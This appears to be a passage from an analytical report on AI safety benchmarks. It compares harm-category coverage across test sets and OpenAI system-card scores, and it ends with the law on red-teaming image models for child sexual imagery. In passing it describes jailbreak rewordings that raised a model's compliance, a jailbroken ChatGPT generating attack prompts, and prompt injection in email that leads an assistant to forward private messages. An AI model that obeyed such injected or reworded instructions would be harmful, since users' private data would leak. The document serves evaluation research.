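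Xie and colleagues then built a balanced set of 440 prompts, ten per category. Nine researchers handled about five categories each. They could reuse old prompts, but many categories didn't have enough good ones. Only 26 of the 440 are identical to earlier prompts.

The count's weak point is that GPT-4 had to give every prompt exactly one label. Privacy comes up in three of the 44 categories: personal data violations, harassment (which includes invading someone's privacy) and hacking (which includes breaches of data privacy). One published example is a request for how to break into a house and steal passwords and financial records from a laptop. It appears under property crimes, so it isn't included in the personal data count.

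A different model might have assigned different topic labels than GPT-4 did. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had three models judge the same requests and responses, and the models frequently disagreed about what was safe. The researchers concluded that relying on any single judge introduces bias. This is only indirect evidence about GPT-4's labels, because the three models were rating safety rather than sorting by topic.

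Even so, the shortage of personal data prompts is probably real, though its size is uncertain. HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two of the ten older sets, have no privacy category of their own, and that doesn't depend on GPT-4.

### Three larger sets

AIR-Bench 2024 has 5,694 prompts for the 314 specific risks in AIR 2024, the taxonomy based on government and company policies. Zeng and colleagues had language models write prompts for each risk, revised them by hand, and kept 1,873. GPT-4o then reworded these in uncommon dialects or added an appeal to authority, and people checked the results. About two-thirds of the prompts are variants of the originals, which average only about six per risk.

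Zeng and colleagues also charted how the prompts in three older sets are distributed across AIR 2024's 45 level-3 categories. The sizes in the next table come from Xie and colleagues.

| Test set | Prompts | Level-3 categories covered |
|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | 330 | 23 (51%) |
| HarmBench | 510 | 12 (26%) |
| SALAD-Bench | About 21,000 | 32 (71%) |

The number of prompts in a test set is a poor guide to how many categories it covers. HEx-PHI covers almost twice as many categories as HarmBench with fewer prompts, and SALAD-Bench has more than 60 times as many prompts as HEx-PHI but covers only nine more categories. Of the 45 categories, 21 appeared in at most one of the three sets.

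To build *ALERT*, Tedeschi, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) started with the attacks that Anthropic's crowdworkers had written in 2021 and 2022. They kept only the first message of each conversation, then used keywords and language models to discard harmless prompts and sort the rest into 32 categories. "Cocaine", for instance, was a keyword for the drugs category. This left about 10,000 prompts, spread very unevenly across the categories because the workers had chosen their own topics.

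To give every category at least 100 prompts, the researchers filled in templates such as "give me {personal information} of {person}" and had a language model paraphrase the results. The finished set has about 15,000 prompts, plus another 30,000 that add jailbreaks and similar tricks.

AILuminate is larger still, with more than 24,000 prompts per language across 12 hazard categories, according to MLCommons. Half the prompts are public for practice, and the official test uses the other half, which is private. Keeping the test prompts private addresses a problem that Xie and colleagues raise about their own set. A developer may train on public prompts, even by accident, which raises the model's score without making the model safer.

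### The count for each harm

The next table gives the number and share of prompts for each harm. The AIR-Bench and AILuminate figures are estimates that assume each risk or category has the same number of prompts. The ALERT figures are minimums, and the real numbers may be much higher.

| Test set | Personal data | Adult sexual content | Sexual content about children | Graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
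| SORRY-Bench, from Xie and colleagues | 10 (2.3%) | 20 (4.5%) | Up to 10 (2.3%) | 10 (2.3%) |
| AIR-Bench, from Zeng and colleagues | About 1,300 (23%) | About 160 (3%) | About 36 (0.6%) | About 90 (1.6%) |
| ALERT, from Tedeschi and colleagues | At least 100 (0.7%) | At least 200 (1.3%) | No category | No category |
| AILuminate official set, from MLCommons | About 1,000 (8%) | About 1,000 (8%) | About 1,000 (8%) | No category |

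The share of personal data prompts in AIR-Bench is ten times that in SORRY-Bench. Sexual content about children makes up a twelfth of AILuminate, the largest share in any of the test sets. ALERT has no category for it, so such prompts would have to go under pornography or miscellaneous crimes. Graphic violence makes up at most 2.3 percent of any test set.

Several of these cells contain fewer relevant prompts than they appear to. SORRY-Bench's category for crimes against children covers trafficking, abduction and forced labour as well as sexual abuse material, and the published example is about child labour. Its "non-sexual explicit content" category is broader than gore, although the example asks for a bloody transformation scene. Half of its 20 prompts on adult sexual content ask for advice, for example on dating apps or adult games. OpenAI's rules allowed such advice by 2024. GPT-4o mostly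 gave it but refused every request to write explicit material, a difference that a single score for all 20 prompts would hide.

None of the four sets has a main category for a minor as the user. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes AILuminate's imagined user as someone "with malicious or vulnerable intent", and a vulnerable user could be a child. Toloka, a company that helped write the prompts, says in *Standardizing AI safety with MLCommons* that it varied who was asking as well as the topic and the phrasing. Even if a few prompts were written from a child's point of view, they would be spread over 12 hazards and would not produce a score for how a model treats children. Researchers have had to build separate benchmarks to measure this.

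### Number and share

The number of prompts in a category determines how precise that category's score is, and its share of all prompts determines how much it affects the total score. A test set can have enough prompts in a category for a precise score but too small a share for the category to affect the total much, or the reverse.

SORRY-Bench has only ten prompts on personal data, so a model that would comply with 26 percent of such requests has about a 5 percent chance of refusing all ten. With 1,000 prompts, a model that would comply with only 0.3 percent of such requests has the same chance of refusing every prompt.

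AIR-Bench devotes a much smaller share of its prompts to sexual content about children than SORRY-Bench does, but it has at least three times as many such prompts. Its 36 or so prompts on the subject are probably versions of about 12 originals, so the advantage is smaller than it looks. A model that refuses a request in standard English will often refuse the same request in dialect, so three versions of one request give less information than three different requests.

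Rewording can still expose failures that plain prompts miss. Xie and colleagues rewrote their 440 prompts in 20 ways, including slang, technical language, other languages and several persuasion techniques. GPT-4o complied with 30 percent of the plain versions and 95 percent of those that misrepresented the request's purpose. A developer with a limited budget may therefore learn more from rewriting 100 prompts than from writing 100 new ones in the same plain style, at least for harms the set already covers.

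In ALERT, the share matters more than the number. Tedeschi and colleagues calculate a model's overall safety score as

S = Σ (|P_c| / |P|) × S_c

where |P_c| is the number of prompts in category c, |P| is the total number of prompts, and S_c is the share of safe responses in that category. A category with the minimum of 100 prompts out of 15,000 has a weight of 0.7 percent. A model could fail every prompt in it and lose less than one point overall. The big categories are largely the topics that Anthropic's workers liked to attack, so their preferences still influence the score of any model that a developer runs on ALERT.

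Published scores for the same model vary widely between test sets. Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, complied with 56 percent of harmful prompts in SORRY-Bench, 47 percent in HarmBench, 24 percent in SALAD-Bench and 2 percent in ALERT. Xie and colleagues, who collected these figures, warn against comparing them directly because the tests also used different judges and settings. But the choice of topics probably explains some of the gap, since SORRY-Bench includes requests for legal advice, which most models answer.

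### One kind of privacy test

The experiments on leakage showed a need for four kinds of test: refusal, memorisation, careless disclosure and inference. Public test sets mostly test refusal, so even 1,300 prompts about personal data can leave most of the risk untested. SORRY-Bench's category covers requests for someone's social security or telephone number, and ALERT's template for personal information is equally direct. AIR-Bench gives full marks only for a refusal.

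Xie and colleagues left out prompts that a model could answer safely. This makes sense for a test of refusal, but it excludes careless disclosure, which starts from a legitimate request. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, each AILuminate test is a single exchange, and the benchmark leaves out hazards that need a longer context or repeated interactions. It therefore doesn't cover an agent that reads a user's inbox and forwards the wrong detail to a colleague.

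### Images and text in 2026

Newer sets increasingly combine images with text. This makes gore more important to test for, because a photograph of an injury can be far more upsetting than a description. SafeAtlas-VL, from August 2026, has 15 harm categories and 55 subcategories. Wang and colleagues built it mainly to train models that act as safety filters. It has 1.5 million training items and a separate test set of 5,000.

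One test set draws on AI-generated pictures and more than 200 million photographs. Two language models wrote thousands of short descriptions of harmful scenes, and software kept the images that closely matched at least one. The scenes the models described therefore influenced which images entered the set. People checked 4,500 items and judged 94.3 percent to be correct, which suggests the labels are mostly accurate but doesn't show whether any kind of scene is missing.

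Unlike SORRY-Bench, the test set is balanced by level of safety rather than by harm. Its 2,000 requests and 2,000 responses are spread evenly over five levels, from clearly safe to clearly unsafe. This suits a test of filters, which have to handle borderline cases, but a developer may not find enough examples of any one of the 15 harms, such as gore, to measure it well.

### Why some harms get few prompts

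In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who design, build or reuse red-team datasets. They asked how people create and evaluate these datasets, why they do it that way, and what tools and support they need. The interviews were semi-structured, so the researchers could follow up on answers to their prepared questions.

Some of the practitioners wrote their prompts from scratch, some adapted existing datasets, and some took them from people's conversations with models. Their professional backgrounds affected whether they saw red teaming as open-ended exploration or as a classification task. The researchers conclude that the way practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook the context, the type of interaction and who the user is. That would help explain why violent material shown to minors is missing, since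 it is a distinct harm only if one considers the user's age. The 22 interviews can show how such a gap arises, but not how common each practice is in the industry.

Reusing a dataset also means reusing its idea of harm. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compare the definitions behind four popular sets:

| Dataset | What counts as harm |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's red-team data | Output that people judged harmful |
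| AdvBench | Output that violates the model's safety constraints |
| BeaverTails | Successful jailbreaks and unsafe output |
| HarmBench | Output in one of a standard list of categories |

A team that adopts AdvBench also adopts its circular definition of harm, which counts only output that breaks models' existing rules. If models have no rule about gore for 13-year-olds, it doesn't count as harm, and nobody writes a prompt for it. AdvBench also has no harm categories, according to the overview by Xie and colleagues, so its users can't spot a missing one by reading the labels.

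Test sets can keep inheriting from earlier ones for years. Anthropic's 2022 attacks were the source material for ALERT and one of eight sources for SALAD-Bench. SALAD-Bench then contributed to the taxonomy of a later image dataset, on which Wang and colleagues based the categories of SafeAtlas-VL. They also added other sources, including company policies and an image version of BeaverTails, so a gap in the original may be filled, but it will remain unless someone notices it.

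Convenience is another likely cause. Prompts about hacking or fraud are easy to write, since one sentence is usually enough and a language model can produce hundreds. A jailbroken ChatGPT wrote all 100 prompts in MaliciousInstruct, one of the ten older sets. Writing one test of careless disclosure takes much more work than writing 100 requests for hacking advice, because the test needs an inbox, some documents, a plausible task and a decision about which details the recipient should see.

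Some harms are also easier to judge than others. Xie and colleagues asked annotators only whether a response gave substantial help with the request, and the annotators agreed almost perfectly, with an average kappa of about 0.9. Anthropic's reviewers, who had no definition of harm, agreed far less. Clear questions produce more reliable scores, so researchers have a good reason to prefer harms that can be judged with one. Personal data and gore are harder to judge this way because the answer often depends on facts outside the response.

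Alvarado Garcia and colleagues likewise argue that red teaming favours risks that are easy to measure, relevant to regulation or already publicly controversial. They base this more on earlier research than on their own interviews. Regulatory relevance does not explain the coverage of personal data well, because privacy has the broadest legal backing of the three harms, yet the older test sets had few prompts about it.

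The difficulty of publishing such tests may better explain that shortage. A public test of whether models have memorised a private person's phone number would have to print the number, or enough of the surrounding text for others to find it, which would expose the person the test was meant to protect. It would also suit only models trained on the page where the number appeared. Developers can run this kind of test privately on their own training data, so its absence from public sets doesn't prove that nobody runs it.

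It may be lawful to publish prompts that ask for sexual content about children but illegal to keep the responses of a model that complies. Researchers who cannot safely collect the responses have little reason to write many such prompts.

### Should every category get the same number?

The case for giving every category the same number of prompts is that none gets neglected. Xie and colleagues argue that failures in the neglected categories can be just as severe as those in the popular ones. With ten prompts per category, each one gets a score, and a company that doesn't mind its model giving legal advice can ignore the score for that category.

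Equal counts are also hard to manipulate once the categories are fixed. A developer can't improve the total by adding easy prompts on fraud.

The trouble is that somebody has to fix the categories. In a set with K categories and equal counts, each has a weight of 1/K. If the designers split one category in two and give each half the full number of prompts, its combined weight becomes

2 / (K + 1)

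which is nearly double when K is large. SORRY-Bench gives personal data 10 of its 440 prompts, or 2.3 percent. Had the researchers divided it into "contact details" and "medical and financial details", it would have had 20 of 450, or 4.4 percent. Nothing about the models, the users or the danger would have changed.

SORRY-Bench splits adult sexual content into two categories, advice and explicit writing. Because the set is designed to be balanced across categories, it has twice as many prompts on adult sexual content as on personal data. AILuminate has three categories related to sex and one for privacy. Among the image-and-text sets from 2026, SafeAtlas-VL has 15 main categories and MMDS has eight, so an equal share for each category would be 6.7 percent in SafeAtlas-VL and 12.5 percent in MMDS.

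AIR-Bench is the most extreme case. It pairs each of eight kinds of privacy violation with nine types of data, which makes privacy 23 percent of its risks. If it counted each kind of violation only once, privacy would make up eight of 250 risks, or 3 percent.

Splitting privacy by type of data helps developers decide what to test. AI agents leak personal preferences far more often than credit card details, so a developer who combined them could miss a serious weakness. But fine categories become a problem when the number of categories also determines how much a harm counts in the total.

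Averaging in stages makes a total score less sensitive to how finely each category is split into specific risks. For AIR-Bench, a developer could first calculate a score for each of the 45 level-3 categories and then average those scores. Privacy occupies two of the categories, so it would have a weight of 4.4 percent however many specific risks it contained. The total would still depend on how the categories were drawn, and another team might have drawn 30 or 60.

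Equal numbers of prompts per category are therefore a sensible starting point when a developer knows nothing about which harms are more likely or more serious. Even when it does, a minimum number per category is worth keeping. But equal counts are a poor reason to trust a total score. A developer can avoid most of this problem by reporting each category separately, with its number of prompts, because splitting a category then adds rows to the table without changing the assessment of the model.

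## What developers report testing

The main evidence of what developers test is the *system cards*, or safety reports, that they publish with new models. Most of OpenAI's cards since 2025 include a table of safe-response rates by harm category, so readers can follow a category from one model to the next. Between October 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI dropped personal data from this table and added graphic violence, which became the lowest-scoring category. Sexual content about children stayed in nearly every table, usually with scores above 90 percent.

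### Why OpenAI made its tests harder

OpenAI introduced its current tests, called Production Benchmarks, in 2025 because its older "standard" tests had become *saturated*, meaning that models scored so close to 100 percent that the results no longer distinguished between them. On the standard personal-data test, GPT-5 Thinking scored slightly below the older model o3, which OpenAI attributed to natural variation. On the harder Production Benchmarks test, OpenAI reported 87.7 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and 83.0 percent for o3.

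The new prompts resemble difficult conversations from real traffic, and OpenAI built them around cases its existing models handled badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes them as typically very long conversations in which past models have already responded badly. The model under test writes the next response, and OpenAI's automated judge scores it.

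When a test is built from prompts that an earlier model failed, its scores can't be used as failure rates. Suppose a model fails in 20 of 100,000 conversations and its developer turns those 20 into a test. The model would score about 0 percent, although it handled 99.98 percent of the conversations properly. If a new model passes 15 of the 20, its score of 75 percent shows that it avoids most of the old failures, but not how often it fails in ordinary use or whether it has new weaknesses.

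Test scores can't rank harms against each other, because the order can change with the prompts used. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the model failed 16.9 percent of the time for violence and 6.7 percent for sexual content on hard prompts. On prompts representative of real traffic, OpenAI estimated that failures were more common for sexual content, at about 0.047 percent, than for violence, at about 0.013 percent.

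Comparing two models on the same hard prompts is more reasonable, though prompts drawn from one model's failures put that model at a disadvantage. In October 2025, OpenAI added a mental health test. The August version of ChatGPT's default model scored 27.3 percent on it, and the October version scored 92.6 percent. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the update, so much of the gain is probably real, but some of it may come from the choice of prompts.

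### Nine months of scores

The next table gives each model's scores from the card published at its release. Instant models answer quickly, while Thinking models reason at length before answering. GPT-5.6 comes in three versions, of which Sol is the most capable and Luna the cheapest.

| Date | Model | Personal data | Violence or gore | Sexual content about children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant, updated | 90.8% | No row | 95.9% |
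| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | 100% | 93.8% | 95.7% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 100% | 93.0% | 90.1% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant | 100% | 94.6% | 93.5% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 96.6% | 95.3% | 97.0% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | No row | 78.1% | No row |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | No row | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | No row | 84.6% | 94.1% |
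| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | No row | 70.3% | 81.0% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | No row | 70.8% | 97.3% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra | No row | 60.0% | 97.4% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | No row | 58.5% | 97.4% |

OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, judges and prompts change. For example, GPT-5.1 Thinking's violence score fell from 93.0 percent in November 2025 to 85.5 percent in March 2026 and 80.0 percent in April. OpenAI tests the latest version of each older model, so the model may have changed a little, but a harder test or a stricter judge is more likely to explain the 13-point drop. The falling scores in the violence column therefore exaggerate how much newer models have deteriorated.

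### The missing personal-data row

OpenAI's personal data scores for three existing models rose by about 9 points in late 2025. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), dated 27 October, the August and October versions of GPT-5 Instant scored 87.6 and 90.8 percent. In the GPT-5.1 card, 16 days later, the same two versions scored 96.6 and 100 percent. GPT-5 Thinking also gained 9 points between its September and November results. Three existing models are unlikely to have improved by about the same amount at once, so OpenAI probably changed the prompts or the judge.

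From then on, the results were nearly perfect. Four cards from November and December 2025 give 13 personal-data scores: nine of 100 percent, three of 96.6 percent and one of 93.1 percent. The last table with a personal-data row seems to be the one for the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, where OpenAI reported 100 percent for both models it compared.

The personal data row was gone by February 2026, when OpenAI released another coding model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that the table shows only "a subset" of the evaluations and that the company keeps improving its categories, but it gives no reason for leaving out personal data. A shorter table made some sense for a coding model, because OpenAI did not think that conversational tests reflected its real risks. That doesn't explain why the row was also missing for the chat models released from March to July.

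The most obvious reason to retire a test is saturation, which means that models already score at or near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives this reason for retiring two older tests of *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads. But OpenAI kept its extremism test even though GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking all scored 100 percent on it. GPT-5.5 then scored 92.5 percent, a drop the table would not have shown if OpenAI had removed the test.

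When a set of jailbreak prompts became too easy, OpenAI removed the examples that all its models handled safely, according to its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It could have done the same with its personal data prompts, or collected new ones.

OpenAI sometimes explains why it removed a test. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), for example, it dropped image tests for illicit behaviour and attack planning because other tests already covered those harms. It gave no such explanation for personal data, so readers cannot tell whether it moved the test, replaced it or stopped running it. The published rows may be only a subset, so OpenAI may still test for personal data without publishing the result.

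The row covered only part of the risk even when OpenAI published it, because a judge that checks responses against a policy can't detect memorisation.

### How many prompts?

OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts in each category, but one can estimate it from the scores. If a model passes k of n prompts, its published score is k/n rounded to three decimal places. A small set of prompts can produce only certain scores, so one can look for the smallest n that produces every published score. The results below are inferences from rounding, and OpenAI has not confirmed them.

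| Category | Published scores | Smallest set that fits | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data, November and December 2025 | 0.931, 0.966, 1.000 | 29 | 27, 28, 29 |
| Extremism, July 2026 | 0.925, 0.962, 0.981, 1.000 | 53 | 49, 51, 52, 53 |
| Gore, July 2026 | 0.585, 0.600, 0.708, 0.800, 0.831, 0.877 | 65 | 38, 39, 46, 52, 54, 57 |

For personal data, a score of 0.966 with a single failure means the set must have 29 prompts, because one failure in 28 would give 0.964 and one in 30 would give 0.967. Two failures in 58 or three in 87 would also give 0.966. With 58 prompts, however, all four imperfect scores would have to come from an even number of failures, which is possible, but 29 is the simpler explanation. The calculation assumes that each prompt counts once and that every model answered the same prompts.

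The earlier personal-data scores don't fit a set of 29. Passing 25 of 29 gives 0.862 and passing 26 gives 0.897, so no result could give October's 0.876. This is further evidence that OpenAI changed the test between October and November.

If the set did have 29 prompts, a perfect score was weak evidence that personal data had stopped being a problem, even on the kind of prompts OpenAI had chosen. A model that fails 10 percent of such prompts would still have about a 5 percent chance (0.9²⁹) of passing all 29. GPT-5.1 Thinking's drop from 100 percent in November to 93.1 percent in December would amount to two failures.

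### The fall in the gore score

In the July 2026 table, scores declined most clearly on gore. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 87.7 percent, GPT-5.4 Thinking 83.1 percent, GPT-5.5 80.0 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 70.8 percent. The cheaper models scored even lower. OpenAI acknowledges that gore is the exception to otherwise similar results but does not give a cause. It points to extra protections in ChatGPT for users it believes may be under 18.

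The score of 70.8 percent means that those protections have to block more than they did with GPT-5.5. The test leaves them out, so the score doesn't mean that teenagers using ChatGPT see gore in 29 percent of such conversations.

Whether the drop is larger than chance would produce depends on which prompts the models failed. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which suits two models that have answered the same prompts. It ignores prompts on which both models pass or both fail. Let b be the number that only the older model passes and c the number that only the newer model passes. If the models are equally good, each of these b + c prompts is equally likely to favour either one, so when b is larger than c,

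p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, i) / 2^(b + c), summed from i = 0 to c

Here C(b + c, i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts from b + c. A small p means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large.

On the inferred set of 65 prompts, GPT-5.5 passed 52 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 46. The evidence that Sol handles gore worse is uncertain without results for each prompt, because the same scores could arise in different ways. If Sol failed six prompts that GPT-5.5 passed and the other 59 results were the same, p would be 0.03. If Sol failed 11 that GPT-5.5 passed but passed five that GPT-5.5 failed, p would be 0.21, and chance could easily explain the difference. Luna passed only 38, and p for that drop is below 0.04 however the failures overlap, so the evidence that Luna handles gore worse than GPT-5.5 is fairly strong.

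Results for the Instant models are less stable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) has a row for "graphic violence or physical injury", and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published two months later, has one for gore:

| Model | Graphic violence, March 2026 | Gore, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 88.9% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 85.2% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 78.1% | 86.7% |
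| GPT-5.5 Instant | – | 70.3% |

GPT-5.3 Instant was the worst of the first three models in March and the best in May. OpenAI had described its apparent decline in March as having low statistical significance, and the May result supports that caution. GPT-5.5 Instant's result also depends on the baseline. Its score is 16 points below its predecessor's May score, a statistically significant drop, but only 8 points below the March score.

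A lower gore score may not be a serious problem for adults. Some of the failed responses may be horror fiction, written at an adult's request, that went slightly further than the policy allows. OpenAI doesn't publish the prompts or grade the failures by severity, so outsiders can't tell these responses from worse ones.

### Sexual content and the filters around it

In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Instant refused fewer requests for sexualised text than the previous model. Its tests suggested that the change did not affect content involving minors, and its existing protections seemed to work well for users it knew to be minors. For all other users, it added system-level safeguards to ChatGPT.

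The published score did not reflect this change. On disallowed sexual content, GPT-5.2 Instant scored 92.7 percent, slightly better than GPT-5.1 Instant's 91.7 percent. OpenAI noticed the change in other internal tests. The benchmark uses past failures, so it can miss a new behavior that its prompts don't trigger.

Scores fell for the next two Instant models. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 86.6 percent in March 2026, down from 92.6 percent for GPT-5.2 Instant in the same table. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 80.6 percent in May. OpenAI released both and relied on filters to compensate. The filter for GPT-5.5 Instant is meant to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users, so OpenAI still treated such content as disallowed in ChatGPT in May. The three GPT-5.6 models scored between 94.4 and 96.6 percent in July, roughly the same as earlier Thinking models.

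Sexual content about children is a more serious matter, and here the missing row in March had a cost. OpenAI left the category out of the GPT-5.3 Instant table but included the model's score in May:

| Model | Sexual content about children, May 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 81.0% |

The March card did not show that GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessor on this harm. By May, ChatGPT had been using the model for two months.

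OpenAI reasonably judged GPT-5.5 Instant comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant in this category because the 3.5-point difference was not statistically significant. But each score in the table is lower than the one before, and the failure rate rose from 7.6 to 19.0 percent between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 Instant. A developer who compares each model only with the previous one can approve a long series of small declines. Comparing each new model with the best earlier one as well would help catch this, especially for a harm that OpenAI prohibits for every user.

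The high scores for the GPT-5.6 models suggest that the decline was specific to the Instant models and that OpenAI knows how to train a model that does better on such prompts. The decline still matters because people use Instant and Thinking models in the same product.

### When the test changes with the model

OpenAI publishes older models' scores beside new ones so that readers can compare them. The comparison is valid only if OpenAI ran the same test on every model, and for at least two tables it may not have done so.

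In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 96.6 percent on sexual content about children, below the older GPT-5.2 Thinking's 99.1 percent. A month later, the GPT-5.5 card listed the same score for GPT-5.4 Thinking but only 94.8 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which made the newer model look better.

The rest of the two tables suggests why. GPT-5.4 Thinking's nine scores were the same in March and April, but seven of the nine changed for both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 Thinking. The two older models' March violence scores match 47 and 50 passes out of 55 prompts, but no whole number of passes out of 65. Their April scores fit a set of 65 prompts, as does GPT-5.4 Thinking's score in both months. OpenAI may have tested GPT-5.4 Thinking on a new version of the benchmark in March, listed its scores beside the older models' scores from the previous version, and retested the older models by April. This is also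 an inference, but it would explain all three patterns.

Merging categories can also make scores hard to compare. By July 2026, OpenAI had combined its hate and harassment tests in one row called "hate". In that row, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking have the same scores they had for hate alone in April, so the row probably doesn't compare every model on the merged test.

Merging categories can also hide a weak one, as the total did in the table of 200 tests. Anthropic combined its tests for grooming and for sexualising children into one child-exploitation evaluation in its report on Claude Mythos Preview, so readers can't tell from the merged score alone whether a model does worse on one than on the other. But the larger set gives a more precise total, so a developer with very few prompts in each category has some reason to merge them.

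The automated judge is another source of error. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8 percent on hate in April, and OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. It also traced some apparent failures in GPT-5.2's jailbreak and image tests to the judge. OpenAI investigated these results because they looked bad. When the judge mistakenly passes a harmful response, the score rises and people are less likely to check.

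### Tests outside the main table

The other tests in the system cards cover the three harms unevenly. OpenAI's image tests check how a model responds to disallowed requests that combine text and pictures. In the July 2026 card, these tests cover hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content. They don't cover gore, although a model could easily produce gory text when discussing or describing a photograph of an injury.

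The jailbreak tests have also changed. In October 2025, OpenAI reported results for four groups of prompts: non-violent crime, violence, sexual content, and a mixture of abuse, disinformation and hate. The fixed set of jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra covers biological, violent and cybersecurity risks. Neither list includes personal data, and only the older one includes sexual content.

OpenAI has put more effort into mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. It now tests for these with simulated users who reply to what the model says, and it judges every response instead of only the last one. OpenAI introduced this method for those three psychological harms, but it could also be useful for violent roleplay, which often becomes graphic gradually. Developers seem to add tests where they have seen problems, which is sensible, but they can take a long time to give the same attention to a harm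 that draws few complaints.

OpenAI reports some of its work on the three harms outside the chat models' cards. Its *Deployment safety* page lists a report on a classifier for CSAM images among its recent updates. None of the other titles there mentions privacy or personal data.

Of the tests in the cards, those for prompt injection come closest to measuring the leaks that agents cause. An attacker might hide an instruction in an email to make an assistant forward private messages. On simulated attacks through email, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 57.5 percent and GPT-5.2 Instant 99.7 percent. OpenAI cautioned that the test prompts came from the same data it had used for training, so the scores don't show how well the model would resist a new kind of attack. GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.79 percent on a tougher automated test, up from 96.23 percent. But agents also pass on private details when nobody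 attacks them, as in the example of the recruiter's update, and resistance to hidden instructions doesn't prevent that.

The GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, improves on earlier reporting in two ways. OpenAI now applies its measure, renamed the "safe completion rate", to a model's actions as well as its words, including actions through services users have connected to ChatGPT. It also reports how often the model refuses harmless requests, which would reveal if a model got a perfect score on gore by refusing to discuss surgery or war. OpenAI found that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on all its safety evaluations while refusing fewer legitimate requests. OpenAI also tested gore and sexual content separately with the protections for users under 18 switched on.

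## Legal limits on testing for sexual content about children

OpenAI's scores for sexual content about children come from written responses. Many chatbots also produce images, and testing those for this content can break the law. A tester who asks for a gory picture and gets one has found a weakness in the model, but doing the same with a sexual picture of a child may be a crime, even if the aim was to fix the model.

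The more illegal images a test elicits, the greater the legal risk. If an image model produces such images in 1 percent of attempts, a tester who makes 1,000 attempts would create about ten, and the developer would need them to understand what went wrong. Good intentions are not necessarily a defence. British testers risked committing an offence even if they created such images inadvertently, according to *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) from the Internet Watch Foundation, a UK charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed.

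### The United States

US federal law treats images and text differently. The statutes define "child pornography" as a *visual* depiction, as the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted in *United States v. Anderegg* (2026). A written story falls outside that definition but can still be illegal if it is obscene. The Supreme Court's obscenity test covers works that describe sexual conduct as well as those that depict it, and federal prosecutors have won convictions over written stories about child abuse. Text-only testing therefore carries less legal risk than image testing in the US, but some risk remains.

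For images, the law depends heavily on whether the child is real. The government may ban people from possessing sexual images of real children even at home. In *Anderegg*, prosecutors accused a man of using the image generator Stable Diffusion to make hundreds of sexual images of children who did not exist, and of sending some to a minor. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of one charge, possessing obscene images at home, because it considered itself bound by Supreme Court decisions from 1969 and 2002, though it had "some concerns" about them. The charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor still stand. *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026) argues that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law.

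The decision gives red teamers little protection. It covers possession at home, but testing a model means producing images, usually at work. A tester also can't know in advance whether a generated face will resemble a real child. Federal law gives a defence to someone who possesses fewer than three obscene images of this kind and promptly destroys or reports them. That defence doesn't cover production, and the test with 1,000 attempts would exceed the limit several times over.

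Testers lack a *safe harbour*, a rule that protects people from prosecution if they meet certain conditions. Mithani (2025) reported in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that no federal safe harbour existed for companies or researchers as of September 2025, and Congress does not appear to have passed one since. Some states, including Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their own possession laws, but testers there can still face federal charges.

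### The United Kingdom and the EU

In the UK it is illegal to make or possess sexual images of children, including wholly AI-generated ones. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (12 November 2025), the government proposed an exception for approved testers. Parliament included the exception in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and the testing provisions took effect on 29 June 2026.

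Those provisions don't protect anyone yet, because they only give ministers the power to create a defence. Three steps have to follow:

1. The government writes regulations that set out the defence, after consulting the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities where their powers are affected.
2. Both houses of Parliament approve the regulations.
3. A minister authorises particular organisations to test, and may attach conditions.

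The government does not appear to have made the regulations by early December 2026. If it has not, a British developer who tests an image model directly runs the same legal risk as before.

Under the planned scheme, ministers could charge testers fees, suspend or withdraw their authorisation, and make breaches of the conditions a crime punishable by a fine, according to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). The defence could also cover tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without consent.

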